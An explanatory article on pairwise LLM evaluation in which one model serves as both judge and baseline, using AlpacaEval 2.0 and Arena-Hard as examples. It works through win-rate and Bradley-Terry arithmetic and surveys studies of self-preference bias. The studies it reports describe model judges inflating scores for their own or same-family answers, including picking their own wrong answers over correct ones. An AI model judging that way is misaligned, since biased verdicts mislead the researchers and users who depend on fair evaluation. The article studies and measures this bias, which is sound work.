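# When one AI model is both the judge and the baseline in pairwise evaluation

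## How pairwise win rates are made, and where the judge is also the baseline

Pairwise evaluation scores large language models on requests that have no answer key, such as drafting an email or explaining a piece of history. An evaluator reads two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one. Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts with a scoring rule) use another language model as the judge. Several of the most popular benchmarks compare each model under evaluation, the challenger, with the stored answers of a single model instead of comparing every pair of models. This single model is the baseline, which some papers call the anchor or the reference. The challenger's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer or, if the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict, the average of those probabilities.

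This procedure allows one model to be both judge and baseline. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that researchers often use to compare training methods, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and also decides whether a challenger's answers are better, so it always compares its own answers with another model's. A judge in this position could distort the level of the scores, the ranking of the models, or the comparison between a challenger and the judge itself, but not necessarily all three. For example, a judge that was equally hard on every challenger would lower all the scores without changing the ranking.

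### One prompt through AlpacaEval 2.0

*AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang, Dubois and colleagues, 2023) combines 805 instructions from five earlier collections into a test set. One instruction is "How did US states get their names?" The project stores answers to all 805 from a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-1106-preview. To score a new model, an evaluator collects its answers to the same instructions.

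The software then places the two answers in a prompt under neutral labels and has the judge pick the better one. It shuffles their order because the developers found that judges tend to favour the answer that comes first. The order depends only on the instruction, so any two challengers' answers to the same instruction appear in the same position.

In version 2.0, the judge outputs a single token (a unit of text) without an explanation, and the software reads the probability the judge assigned to each label. If the challenger's label has a probability of 0.3, the challenger gets 0.3 of a win on that prompt, whereas a yes-or-no verdict would have given it zero. Two identical answers get half a win each. The win rate is the average over all 805 prompts.

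For the question about the states, the developers show a result from a variant of the judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo but gives a short reason. The challenger was an earlier GPT-4. Both answers sorted the names by language of origin. The judge chose the baseline's answer, describing it as more detailed and better structured, with bold headings and a wider range of examples, and the challenger scored zero. GPT-4 Turbo had picked its own answer over another model's, which may well have been the right choice, but one case isn't enough to tell.

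Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write the calculation as

win rate(m, b) = 100 × E[f(z_m, z_b, x)],

where x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the answers of challenger m and baseline b, f is the judge's probability of preferring the challenger, and E is the average over instructions. Two properties follow. Exchanging the roles of challenger and baseline turns a win rate of w into 100 − w, and a model compared with itself gets exactly 50. GPT-4 Turbo therefore sits at 50.0 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard by definition. In the 2024 results that Dubois and colleagues report, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus has a win rate of 29.0 and the earlier GPT-4 one of 23.6. Since March 2024 the leaderboard has ranked models by a length-controlled win rate, an estimate, made from the same judgments, of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

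### Why one baseline, and why a strong model got both jobs

The main reason to use a single baseline is that it requires fewer comparisons. M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of comparisons needed to cover every pair grows with the square of M. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, compared every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, which took 173,250 comparisons for each judge. Using a single baseline takes about 16,500. The difference matters even more for a leaderboard that keeps growing. Adding a twenty-third model would take 16,500 more comparisons if every pair is compared, but only 750 with a single baseline, and nobody would have to recompute the older scores.

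AlpacaEval originally used different models as the baseline and the judge. In version 1, the baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* let users choose GPT-4, Claude or ChatGPT as the judge. Strong models soon beat that baseline in most comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 itself won 95.3% of the time, Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%, so a model better than GPT-4 could score at most 4.7 points higher.

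On 3 January 2024 the developers replaced both the baseline and the judge, and they explained each change separately. They wanted a baseline that made the benchmark harder and reflected the state of the art. They also wanted a good judge at a lower price, and GPT-4 Turbo cost about half as much as GPT-4. A strong, recent and fairly cheap model was a natural candidate for either role, but the developers' reasons didn't require using the same model for both.

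In version 1, GPT-4 judged its own answers only when it was also the model being scored. GPT-4 Turbo judges its own answers in every version 2.0 comparison because it is also the baseline.

### Same model, same family, unrelated models

AlpacaEval 2.0 is the clearest example of a judge-as-baseline design, in which one model has both roles. The overlap is looser when the judge and baseline are different models from the same family, meaning the same developer or line of development, and so are likely to share training data and style. In other designs, the judge and baseline come from different developers and have no known connection.

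In the first version of Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge and the baseline come from the same model family. Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) built the benchmark from prompts submitted to Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors send one prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They grouped 200,000 prompts into about 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo rate each prompt for qualities such as specificity and complexity, discarded the low-rated ones, and sampled two prompts from each of 250 topics. The resulting 500 prompts lean heavily towards technical problem-solving.

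The default baseline is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the default judge is GPT-4 Turbo, as the project's *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset card also states. The judge is instructed to write its own answer before choosing one of five verdicts, which range from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. A strong preference for the baseline counts against a challenger more than a slight one.

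Arena-Hard-Auto also handles reading order differently from AlpacaEval. Its judge compares the answers to each prompt twice, with their positions swapped the second time, which makes 1,000 judgments per challenger at a cost of about $20. If a judge always picked the answer it read first, the two judgments would cancel out on each prompt. AlpacaEval uses a single judgment per prompt, with the answers in random order, so this bias cancels out only on average across many prompts.

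That configuration has remained in use after its original models became outdated. The *Arena Hard* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, still lists gpt-4-1106-preview as the default judge and GPT-4-0314 as the baseline. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) used the newer GPT-4.1 as the judge for Arena-Hard but kept the 2023 baseline, so both models were still from OpenAI. For AlpacaEval 2.0, the same paper used the default, GPT-4 Turbo, as both judge and baseline.

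In Arena-Hard v2.0, the default judge and the baseline come from the same developer in only one of the benchmark's two parts. The benchmark has 500 hard prompts, mostly software engineering, mathematics and logic, and 250 creative writing prompts, with a separate baseline for each part. The project's precomputed results, which *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces, use GPT-4.1 as the default judge. On the hard prompts, o3-mini scores 50.0, which marks it as the baseline. Like GPT-4.1, it is an OpenAI model, but it belongs to a separate line of models that reason at length before answering. The creative writing baseline is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is unrelated to the judge. Using a Gemini judge would reverse the pattern, because the overlap depends on which judge is paired with which baseline.

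A third party's configuration can also make the judge and the baseline the same model for every prompt. In January 2026, bzantium (2026), a contributor to NVIDIA's NeMo Skills toolkit, proposed a version of Arena-Hard v2.0 in *Add Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark support* that used o3-mini as both the baseline for all 750 prompts and the default judge. When a maintainer asked whether the results matched the official ones, bzantium also ran the evaluation with GPT-4.1 as judge. The maintainer closed the proposal on 31 January in favour of another version, in which he had fixed "a few issues" that he did not list there.

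| Benchmark and configuration | Judge | Baseline | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1, GPT-4 judge | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Same developer |
| AlpacaEval 1, Claude judge | Claude | text-davinci-003 | Unrelated |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Same model |
| Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | Same family |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard prompts | GPT-4.1 | o3-mini | Same developer |
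| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative writing | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Unrelated |
| NeMo Skills proposal, January 2026 | o3-mini | o3-mini | Same model |

### From win rates to rankings

Win rates are awkward to add and subtract because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. Statisticians therefore often convert a probability p to its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A win rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has about 1.39, and 20% has about −1.39. On this scale, the step from 90% to 95% (0.75) is larger than the step from 50% to 60% (0.41), which fits the intuition that a win rate is harder to raise when it is already close to 100%.

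The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, builds on the same scale. It gives every system i a single strength s_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

The log-odds of a win then equal the difference in strengths, s_i − s_j. Suppose challenger A beats the baseline 80% of the time and challenger B beats it 60% of the time. Their strengths relative to the baseline are 1.39 and 0.41, a difference of 0.98, so the model predicts that A would beat B about 73% of the time, even though the two were never compared directly. Ranking challengers on a leaderboard with one baseline relies on the same kind of inference. It assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, A would beat B.

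Chatbot Arena estimates each model's strength by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its visitors' votes, which cover many different pairings. Arena-Hard-Auto uses the same method, then converts the strengths back into win rates against its baseline. Because every challenger faces only the baseline, the fit adds little. A challenger's strength is the log-odds of its win rate, so ranking by either gives the same order.

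Benchmark developers usually check that order against Chatbot Arena's. The site, now called Arena, has published leaderboards for almost three years and, by its own count, covers hundreds of models across ten arenas. Dubois and colleagues treat its ranking as a "silver standard", the largest public record of human preferences between models, though it probably has its own biases.

The usual measure of agreement is a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the models' positions in the two lists. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that both lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two lists of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, rho is 0.9 and tau is 0.8, so the two measures are not interchangeable. On one set of 20 leading models,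 Li, Chiang and colleagues found a rho of 0.93 and a tau of 0.80 between Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena.

Both measures depend only on the order of the models. If every challenger's win rate fell by ten points or was cut in half while the baseline stayed fixed at 50, the challengers' rank correlation with human votes would not change. A high correlation is therefore evidence about the order of the models, but not about the level of their scores.

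### What readers take the number to mean

Claude 3 Opus's win rate of 29.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0 supports three different statements. The first is that an evaluator would prefer its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's about three times in ten. The second is that it ranks above the earlier GPT-4, which scored 23.6%. The third is that it lost to GPT-4 Turbo, because 29.0% is below 50%. The evidence for this third statement consists entirely of GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of its own answers against a competitor's.

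In practice, readers make all three kinds of statement. When Alibaba's Qwen team released a reasoning model that scored 79.7 on Arena-Hard v2, VentureBeat's *It's Qwen's summer* reported both the score and the model's lead over its competitors. *RSI Arena* (October 2026) lists Arena-Hard v2 scores from 0.6 for a base model, which has not been trained as an assistant, to 12.0 for NVIDIA's instruction-tuned model. Readers can tell from scores this low alone that the models are nowhere near the baseline.

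The heaviest users of single-baseline evaluation are probably researchers who develop methods of fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, its users include the papers that introduced DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, four well-known methods for steering a model towards preferred answers. Among more recent papers, *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, relies on Arena-Hard, and *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* compares versions of one small Llama model by their win rates on both benchmarks. These researchers need the order of closely matched models to be right, and often the size of the gap as well, because they report gains of a few points.

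Much of AlpacaEval's appeal is that a run takes under three minutes and costs less than $10. A team can repeat it after every change to its training recipe, which it could not do with thousands of human votes. The benchmark's developers recommend it as a quick proxy during development, but advise against using it in place of human evaluation for major decisions such as whether to release a model.

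## What a judge's preference for its own text does to a win rate

Adding one term to the Bradley-Terry model lets us calculate how a judge's preference for its own text affects win rates. The model below is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are worked examples, although several research groups have used similar models.

Without favouritism, the log-odds that challenger m beats baseline b equal the difference between their strengths. Now suppose that the judge also wrote the baseline's answers and gives them a bonus s that their quality doesn't justify. Then

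log-odds(m beats b) = (strength of m) − (strength of b) − s.

Here, a challenger's true win rate means the win rate the same judge would give it if s were zero. That could still differ from the win rate human readers would give it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use the same sum, written from the judge's side. They set the probability that judge A prefers its own answer to model B's at σ(δ + b_A), where δ is the difference in quality, b_A is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. They also assume that the judge has no bias for or against B's answer, which matters for rankings.

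### The same bonus against every challenger

A bonus of 0.4 cuts every challenger's odds of winning by about a third. The effect on the win rate depends on where the challenger starts:

| True win rate | Win rate with a bonus of 0.4 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 40.1% | 9.9 |
| 55% | 45.0% | 10.0 |
| 70% | 61.0% | 9.0 |

When the judge's preference for its own text subtracts the same bonus, s, from every challenger's log-odds of winning, every win rate falls but the challengers stay in the same order. If s is small, a challenger's win rate falls by about s × p(1 − p), where p is its true win rate. The drop is therefore largest in nearly even contests and small for very weak challengers.

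The preference also changes the gaps between challengers' win rates. A training method that raises a model's true win rate from 20% to 25% would appear to raise it from 14.4% to 18.3%, a gain of 3.9 points instead of 5. A true rise from 70% to 75% would appear as a gain of 5.8 points. Log-odds avoid this problem. The scores 14.4% and 40.1% have log-odds of −1.79 and −0.40, which differ by 1.39, as do the log-odds of the true win rates, 20% and 50%. When two challengers face the same judge and baseline, s cancels out of the difference in their log-odds, so that difference can be calculated without knowing s.

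A judge's preference for its own text lowers every challenger's win rate but leaves the judge's own score at 50%, so it distorts any comparison between a challenger and the judge. If the preference adds 0.4 to the log-odds that the judge picks its own text, a challenger that truly wins 55% of the time scores 45.0% and appears to have lost. The judge would rank above every challenger whose true win rate against it is below 59.9%.

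### A bonus that depends on the challenger

The ranking of challengers is reliable only if they all face the same bonus. Suppose the bonus shrinks when a challenger's text resembles the judge's. Challenger A resembles the judge, has a true win rate of 50%, and faces a bonus of only 0.1. Challenger B writes differently, has a true win rate of 55%, and faces the full 0.4. A then scores 47.5% and B scores 45.0%, so the weaker model ranks higher. B is 0.20 stronger in log-odds but loses 0.30 more to the bonus. Any two challengers will swap places when the stronger one loses more to the bonus than the other does, by an amount greater than its lead in strength.

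*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves the same condition for judges that favour elaborate answers. It also shows that collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the verdicts converge on the wrong order.

A small change in win rate can swap two models at the top of a leaderboard. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between neighbours among the ten highest length-controlled win rates in a snapshot of AlpacaEval 2.0. For win rates between 30% and 70%, that gap is about 0.05 in log-odds.

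The bonus probably varies. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had human annotators and nine language models score the same 5,364 answers. They fitted a regression with one term for a judge's own answers and another for answers from the rest of its family. The GPT and Claude judges gave inflated scores to answers from other models in their families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

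In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers would receive the own-text bonus, and challengers from OpenAI would receive a family bonus that offsets part of it. Other challengers would receive no bonus. When an OpenAI model is compared with an outsider, the own-text bonus cancels, leaving only the family bonus, which doesn't depend on the baseline. If an unrelated model of equal strength replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, the weaker model, A, would therefore still be ahead, with 57.4% to B's 55.0%. On this account, using the judge as the baseline distorts the level of the win rates and the comparison with the judge, but the wrong order comes from the choice of judge.

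Alternatively, the judge might favour its own text less against A because it has trouble telling A's similar answers from its own. If so, an unrelated baseline would restore the correct order, with A at 50% and B at 55%. Both explanations fit the original scores equally well, so only changing the baseline could show which is right.

A challenger's developer is at best a rough predictor of the bonus the judge gives its own text against that challenger. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared five judges' verdicts with human votes on 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured models from their own developers more than the human voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Anthropic's models less than the voters did, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's models but strongly favoured Anthropic's.

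The distinction between errors in win rates and errors in their order doesn't depend on using log-odds. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a judge by how often it is right. Suppose a judge picks the challenger in 75% of the cases where humans would, and the baseline in 90% of the cases where humans would. Two challengers with true win rates of 50% and 55% would then score 42.5% and 45.8%, which are too low but in the right order. If the judge instead picked the weaker challenger in 85% of the cases where humans would, that challenger would score 47.5% and rank above the stronger one.

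Fiedler shows that this can happen with real data, in a case study where judges marked two models' answers to exam questions as right or wrong. Mistral Large, which is related to neither model, was much better at telling right biology answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. A correction that assumed equal error rates for both models then gave the wrong model as the more accurate one, with high confidence. Bias that varies between models can therefore reverse a comparison even when the judge is unrelated to both.

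### Why one judge and one baseline cannot reveal the bonus

A leaderboard with one judge and one baseline doesn't provide enough information to work out s. The formula subtracts the sum of the baseline's strength and the bonus, so an unbiased judge with a baseline 0.4 stronger would produce the same scores of 14.4%, 40.1% and 61.0%. Adding challengers doesn't help, because each one's strength is also unknown. Dubois and colleagues drop the baseline's strength from AlpacaEval's length regression for a related reason. When the baseline is constant, the challengers' terms absorb its strength, and they would absorb a constant bonus too.

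The judge's own score can't be used to estimate s either. When the baseline is compared with itself, both answers receive the bonus, so GPT-4 Turbo would score 50.0 whatever the value of s.

A judge that prefers its own answers more than half the time may not be biased. In one of the pairings that Chen and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time. A panel of three other models gave Qwen a higher win rate, 54.5%. Llama's judgments alone might have suggested that Qwen favored its own answers, because Qwen's win rate was 50.0% with Llama as the judge.

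Xu and colleagues prove that the problem holds more generally. They give each answer a quality θ and a feature x, such as being elaborate or coming from the judge's own model family, and let c be the effect of that feature on the judge. Comparisons can reveal only the sum θ + cx. If the answers with the feature are slightly better than assumed and the judge is correspondingly less biased, every predicted verdict stays the same. In tests with real judges, the verdicts contained no information about c, even when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold.

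An analyst can still estimate c by adding an assumption, usually that quality and the feature are uncorrelated. For self-preference, this would mean that models related to the judge are no better on average than other models. That seems doubtful, since evaluators tend to choose judges from the strongest families. In Xu and colleagues' main simulation, the correction helped when the correlation was low but did harm when the correlation exceeded about 0.45.

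The solution is to add outside information. One option is a small set of trusted labels. Another is to show the judge the same content with and without the feature, which worked well when Xu and colleagues compared short and elaborate versions of the same facts. Authorship is harder to vary this way because having another model rewrite an answer may also change its quality.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human scores as the outside information. In one of their illustrations, a judge's rating is 0.8 times the human score, plus 0.25 if the answer is its own. An answer that humans score at 0.5 gets 0.65 from the judge if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if another model did. Without the human scores, this bonus would barely show if the judge writes poor answers and would look far too large if it writes good ones.

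### What several judges can reveal

A second judge makes it possible to estimate the sum of two models' preferences for their own text, but not each preference separately. Suppose models J and K both judge the contest between their own answers, and s_J and s_K are the bonuses they give their own text. J's log-odds for its own answer are (strength of J) − (strength of K) + s_J, and K's log-odds for J's answer are (strength of J) − (strength of K) − s_K. Subtracting the second from the first removes the strengths and leaves s_J + s_K. If J gives its own answers a win rate of 60% and K gives J's answers 45%, the two bonuses add up to about 0.61 in log-odds. They could be equal, or one judge's bonus could account for the whole amount.

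With more judges and more models, researchers can estimate how much more one judge favours a model than the other judges do. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, models self-preference as an interaction between grader and model. Its worked example uses simulated data and adds a grader from a second model family to detect self-preference.

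In a fully crossed experiment with real models, Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families compare answers from every pair of those families on 194 prompts. Each judge read every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so the experiment measured favouritism towards other models in the judge's family, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge's own text. In the table, support is the average share of contests that a judge awarded to a family, counting a tie or a pair of contradictory verdicts as half.

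| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference between judges | Own judge's support for it minus support for other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 51% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 54% | 8 points | 16 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 46% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 0 points |

The comparison in the last column, which many people would make first, is misleading. It makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge perfectly fair, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, and this measure correlated at 0.95 with the families' strength. Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge gives Qwen and Yi the same lift of about 8 points. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies the same idea to medical answers, comparing a judge's ranking of an answer with outside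 judges' rankings of it.

Judges can also differ in how sharply they separate good answers from bad ones, and this can look like favouritism. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the difference in strength by a number specific to each judge. Suppose J's answers are better than K's by 0.5 and neither judge is biased, but J's multiplier is 2 and K's is 1. J then gives its own answers a win rate of 73.1%, while K gives J's answers 62.2%. The subtraction above would give a combined bonus of 0.5 that doesn't exist. The paper's model has no term for self-preference, but one remedy based on it is to estimate each judge's multiplier from contests between models unrelated to any of the judges.

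Crossing judges can't detect a bias that all of them share. Every judge in Han and Kim's study rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the human voters did, and without the human votes, those ratings would have looked like a sign of weaker models. Shared errors seem to be common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a set of ten judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *CARE* (2026) tries to separate quality from influences that affect several judges by treating both as hidden factors behind the scores, but this works only if the scores have the structure the method assumes.

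A bonus measured for one judge also does little to predict another judge's bonus. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) fitted a model in which each of ten judges could have its own self-preference. The average self-preference did not differ significantly from zero on any dimension scored, but individual judges varied widely around it.

### Averages over many prompts

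The formula treats a win rate as a single probability, but AlpacaEval's win rate is the average of 805 probabilities, one for each prompt. Subtracting the bonus from the log-odds on each prompt and then averaging the resulting probabilities can give a quite different win rate from subtracting it once from the log-odds of the average. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) applies the log-odds formula to single prompts, without a bonus, to measure how far a judge's preferences depart from transitivity.

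Suppose a challenger C is much better than the baseline on half the prompts, with log-odds of 2, and much worse on the other half, with log-odds of −2. Its true win rate is 50%. If the judge gives the baseline a bonus of 0.4 in log-odds on every prompt, C's win rate falls to 45.8%. It would fall to 40.1% if the two models were evenly matched on every prompt, but a small bonus rarely changes the verdict when one answer is much better. Converting 45.8% back to log-odds would therefore put the bonus at 0.17, less than half its actual size.

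This weakens the earlier result that a constant bonus leaves the order unchanged. Suppose challenger D has a true win rate of 52% on every prompt. The same bonus lowers its measured win rate to 42.1%, so D ranks below C despite being slightly better. A constant bonus guarantees the right order only if the challengers' strengths are spread over the prompts in a similar way. That is more plausible for two versions of one model than for a coding specialist and a general assistant.

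The bonus probably isn't constant across prompts either. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, most judges favoured themselves more on open-ended questions than on summaries. To interpret their measure as a scaled version of the average bias, Chen and colleagues have to assume that the bias is nearly unrelated to the quality gap. The whole approach also assumes that preferences are transitive, but those of language-model judges sometimes aren't.

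Hard prompts also make self-preference difficult to measure, because a model that answers a question badly may also be bad at judging answers to it. Some of its votes for its own poor answer will then be mistakes rather than self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often the judge chooses its own poor answer with how often it chooses a similarly poor answer from another model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

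## Experiments that measure self-preference with answer quality held fixed

To distinguish self-preference bias from a justified preference for the better answer, researchers need outside evidence of quality, such as human votes, an answer key or the verdicts of unrelated models.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared model judges with human voters. Six models answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. With ties excluded, GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. Claude-v1's was 25% higher when it was the judge, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself.

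Zheng and colleagues did not conclude from this that the models were biased, because the judges also rated some other models higher than people did, and the differences were small for the amount of data. Later researchers used tighter controls.

### Questions with an answer key

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks whose answers a computer can check: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+). They tested 11 judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, from 3 to 72 billion parameters in size. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, ranging from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

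Their first measure, the self-preference ratio, is the share of all contests that the judge awards to itself:

self-preference ratio = (contests in which the judge picks its own answer) / (all contests).

This is a judge-as-baseline design, because the judge's own answers appear in every comparison. The self-preference ratio, the opponents' average win rate and the share of ties add up to 100%, so a high ratio and a low opponent win rate are the same result. On MATH500, the ratio was 55.2% for Qwen2.5-72B and 12.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model also solved more of the problems, so its higher ratio doesn't show that it is more biased. Across the 11 judges, the ratio rose with the share of tasks the judge solved, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three sets.

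To separate merit from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues then kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct. They call it legitimate self-preference when the judge picks its own correct answer, and harmful self-preference when it picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. They measure the two as

legitimate self-preference ratio = (picks its own answer, and is right) / (picks its own answer)

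harmful self-preference propensity = (picks its own answer, and is wrong) / (its own answer is wrong).

The legitimate ratio and the harmful propensity can both be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge and a challenger meet on 100 such questions. The judge answered 90 correctly and picks its own answer on 88 of those. It answered 10 incorrectly and picks its own answer on 8 of those. Its legitimate ratio is 88/96, or 92%, and its harmful propensity is 8/10, or 80%. The challenger should have a win rate of 10% but gets 4%, with two wins for correct answers and two for incorrect ones.

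*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives the general formula for this error. If a judge deserves to win a share A of the contests, then

error in its own win rate = (1 − A) × (how often it picks its own worse answer) − A × (how often it rejects its own better answer).

In the example, this is 0.10 × 0.80 − 0.90 × 0.022, or six percentage points in the judge's favour.

Real judges resembled the one in the example. When Qwen2.5-72B or Llama-3.3-70B picked its own answer, that answer was correct more than 95% of the time on MATH500 and between 81% and 89% of the time on the other two sets. But when Qwen2.5-72B had made a mistake and its opponent had not, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 30% and 48%. Judges that solved more problems tended to have a higher harmful propensity, although the pattern was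 weak on the programming tasks.

The 86% comes from very few problems, because a strong model makes few mistakes that a weaker opponent avoids. In a later replication, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* lists only 20 such cases for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. The 86% is also an unweighted average across opponents. The rate was 100% against five of them, but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small, the two most likely to be right where the judge was wrong.

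### Other models and people as the measure of quality

Most prompts in AlpacaEval have no answer key. For such prompts, Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose log-odds formula appeared in the previous section, use a panel of three unrelated models as "gold judges": GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score is a simple difference:

DBG score = (win rate the judge gives its own answers) − (win rate the gold judges give the same answers).

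A positive score indicates self-preference bias. The researchers sampled 500 prompts from each of three datasets, including AlpacaEval, and limited the length of the answers. When they paired Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the score fell from 41.7 points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. They recommend using larger models as judges.

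The small scores at the upper end may be noise. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for example, gave itself 62.8% and the gold judges gave it 60.2%, a difference of 2.6 points. If a judge and the panel disagree on a fifth of 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so a score of 2.6 is compatible with no bias.

The panel of gold judges is a reasonable but inexact substitute for human annotators. In a check on 100 AlpacaEval prompts, the panel gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a win rate of 66% against a smaller model from the same family, and human annotators gave it 63%. The panel and the annotators picked the same answer on 74 of the prompts. Their disagreements on the other 26 largely cancelled out in the win rate, but they might not cancel out if the panel consistently favored one model's style.

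The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, which relies on human scores instead of a panel, also allows for one judge being stricter than another. In full, it is

judge's score = constant + strictness of the judge + β × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from the judge's family) + effect of the quality being scored + noise.

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and γ is the self-preference bias. If a judge scores every model half a point too high, its strictness term changes but γ does not. Without that term, comparing the judge's scores with human scores would make the judge look self-favouring.

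The estimates of γ were positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two earlier Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. The negative estimate came mainly from faithfulness to the source text, a criterion on which the Llama judge marked its own answers down although people saw little difference between models. The biases were around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but nearly all the average scores were above 0.90, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02.

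The results barely changed when the researchers controlled for length, and they were similar when scores from a different family of models replaced the human ones. But the human scores were noisy. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts chance agreement, averaged only 0.28. A regression on noisy scores removes only part of the difference in quality, so a judge that writes better answers than its competitors can appear biased. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models in the study.

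In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) compared each judge with all the other judges at once, using models that read both images and text. Twelve models each wrote captions for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions one at a time, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, producing 1.296 million scores.

The researchers average the scores into a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. They first rescale each column so that strict and lenient judges have the same mean and spread. Then they rescale each row to remove differences in writer quality. Each resulting entry shows whether a judge rates a writer unusually high compared with the other judges. A model's self-preference score is the entry where its row and column meet.

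All 12 self-preference scores were above zero, both with and without the human captions. If the sign of each score were a coin toss, that would happen about once in 4,000 tries. With human captions, the lowest scores were 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.55 for GPT-4o, and the highest was 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, close to the maximum possible with 12 judges. The scores are measured in standard deviations, so even a small disagreement between a judge and the others about its own captions can produce a high score if the other judges nearly agree with each other.

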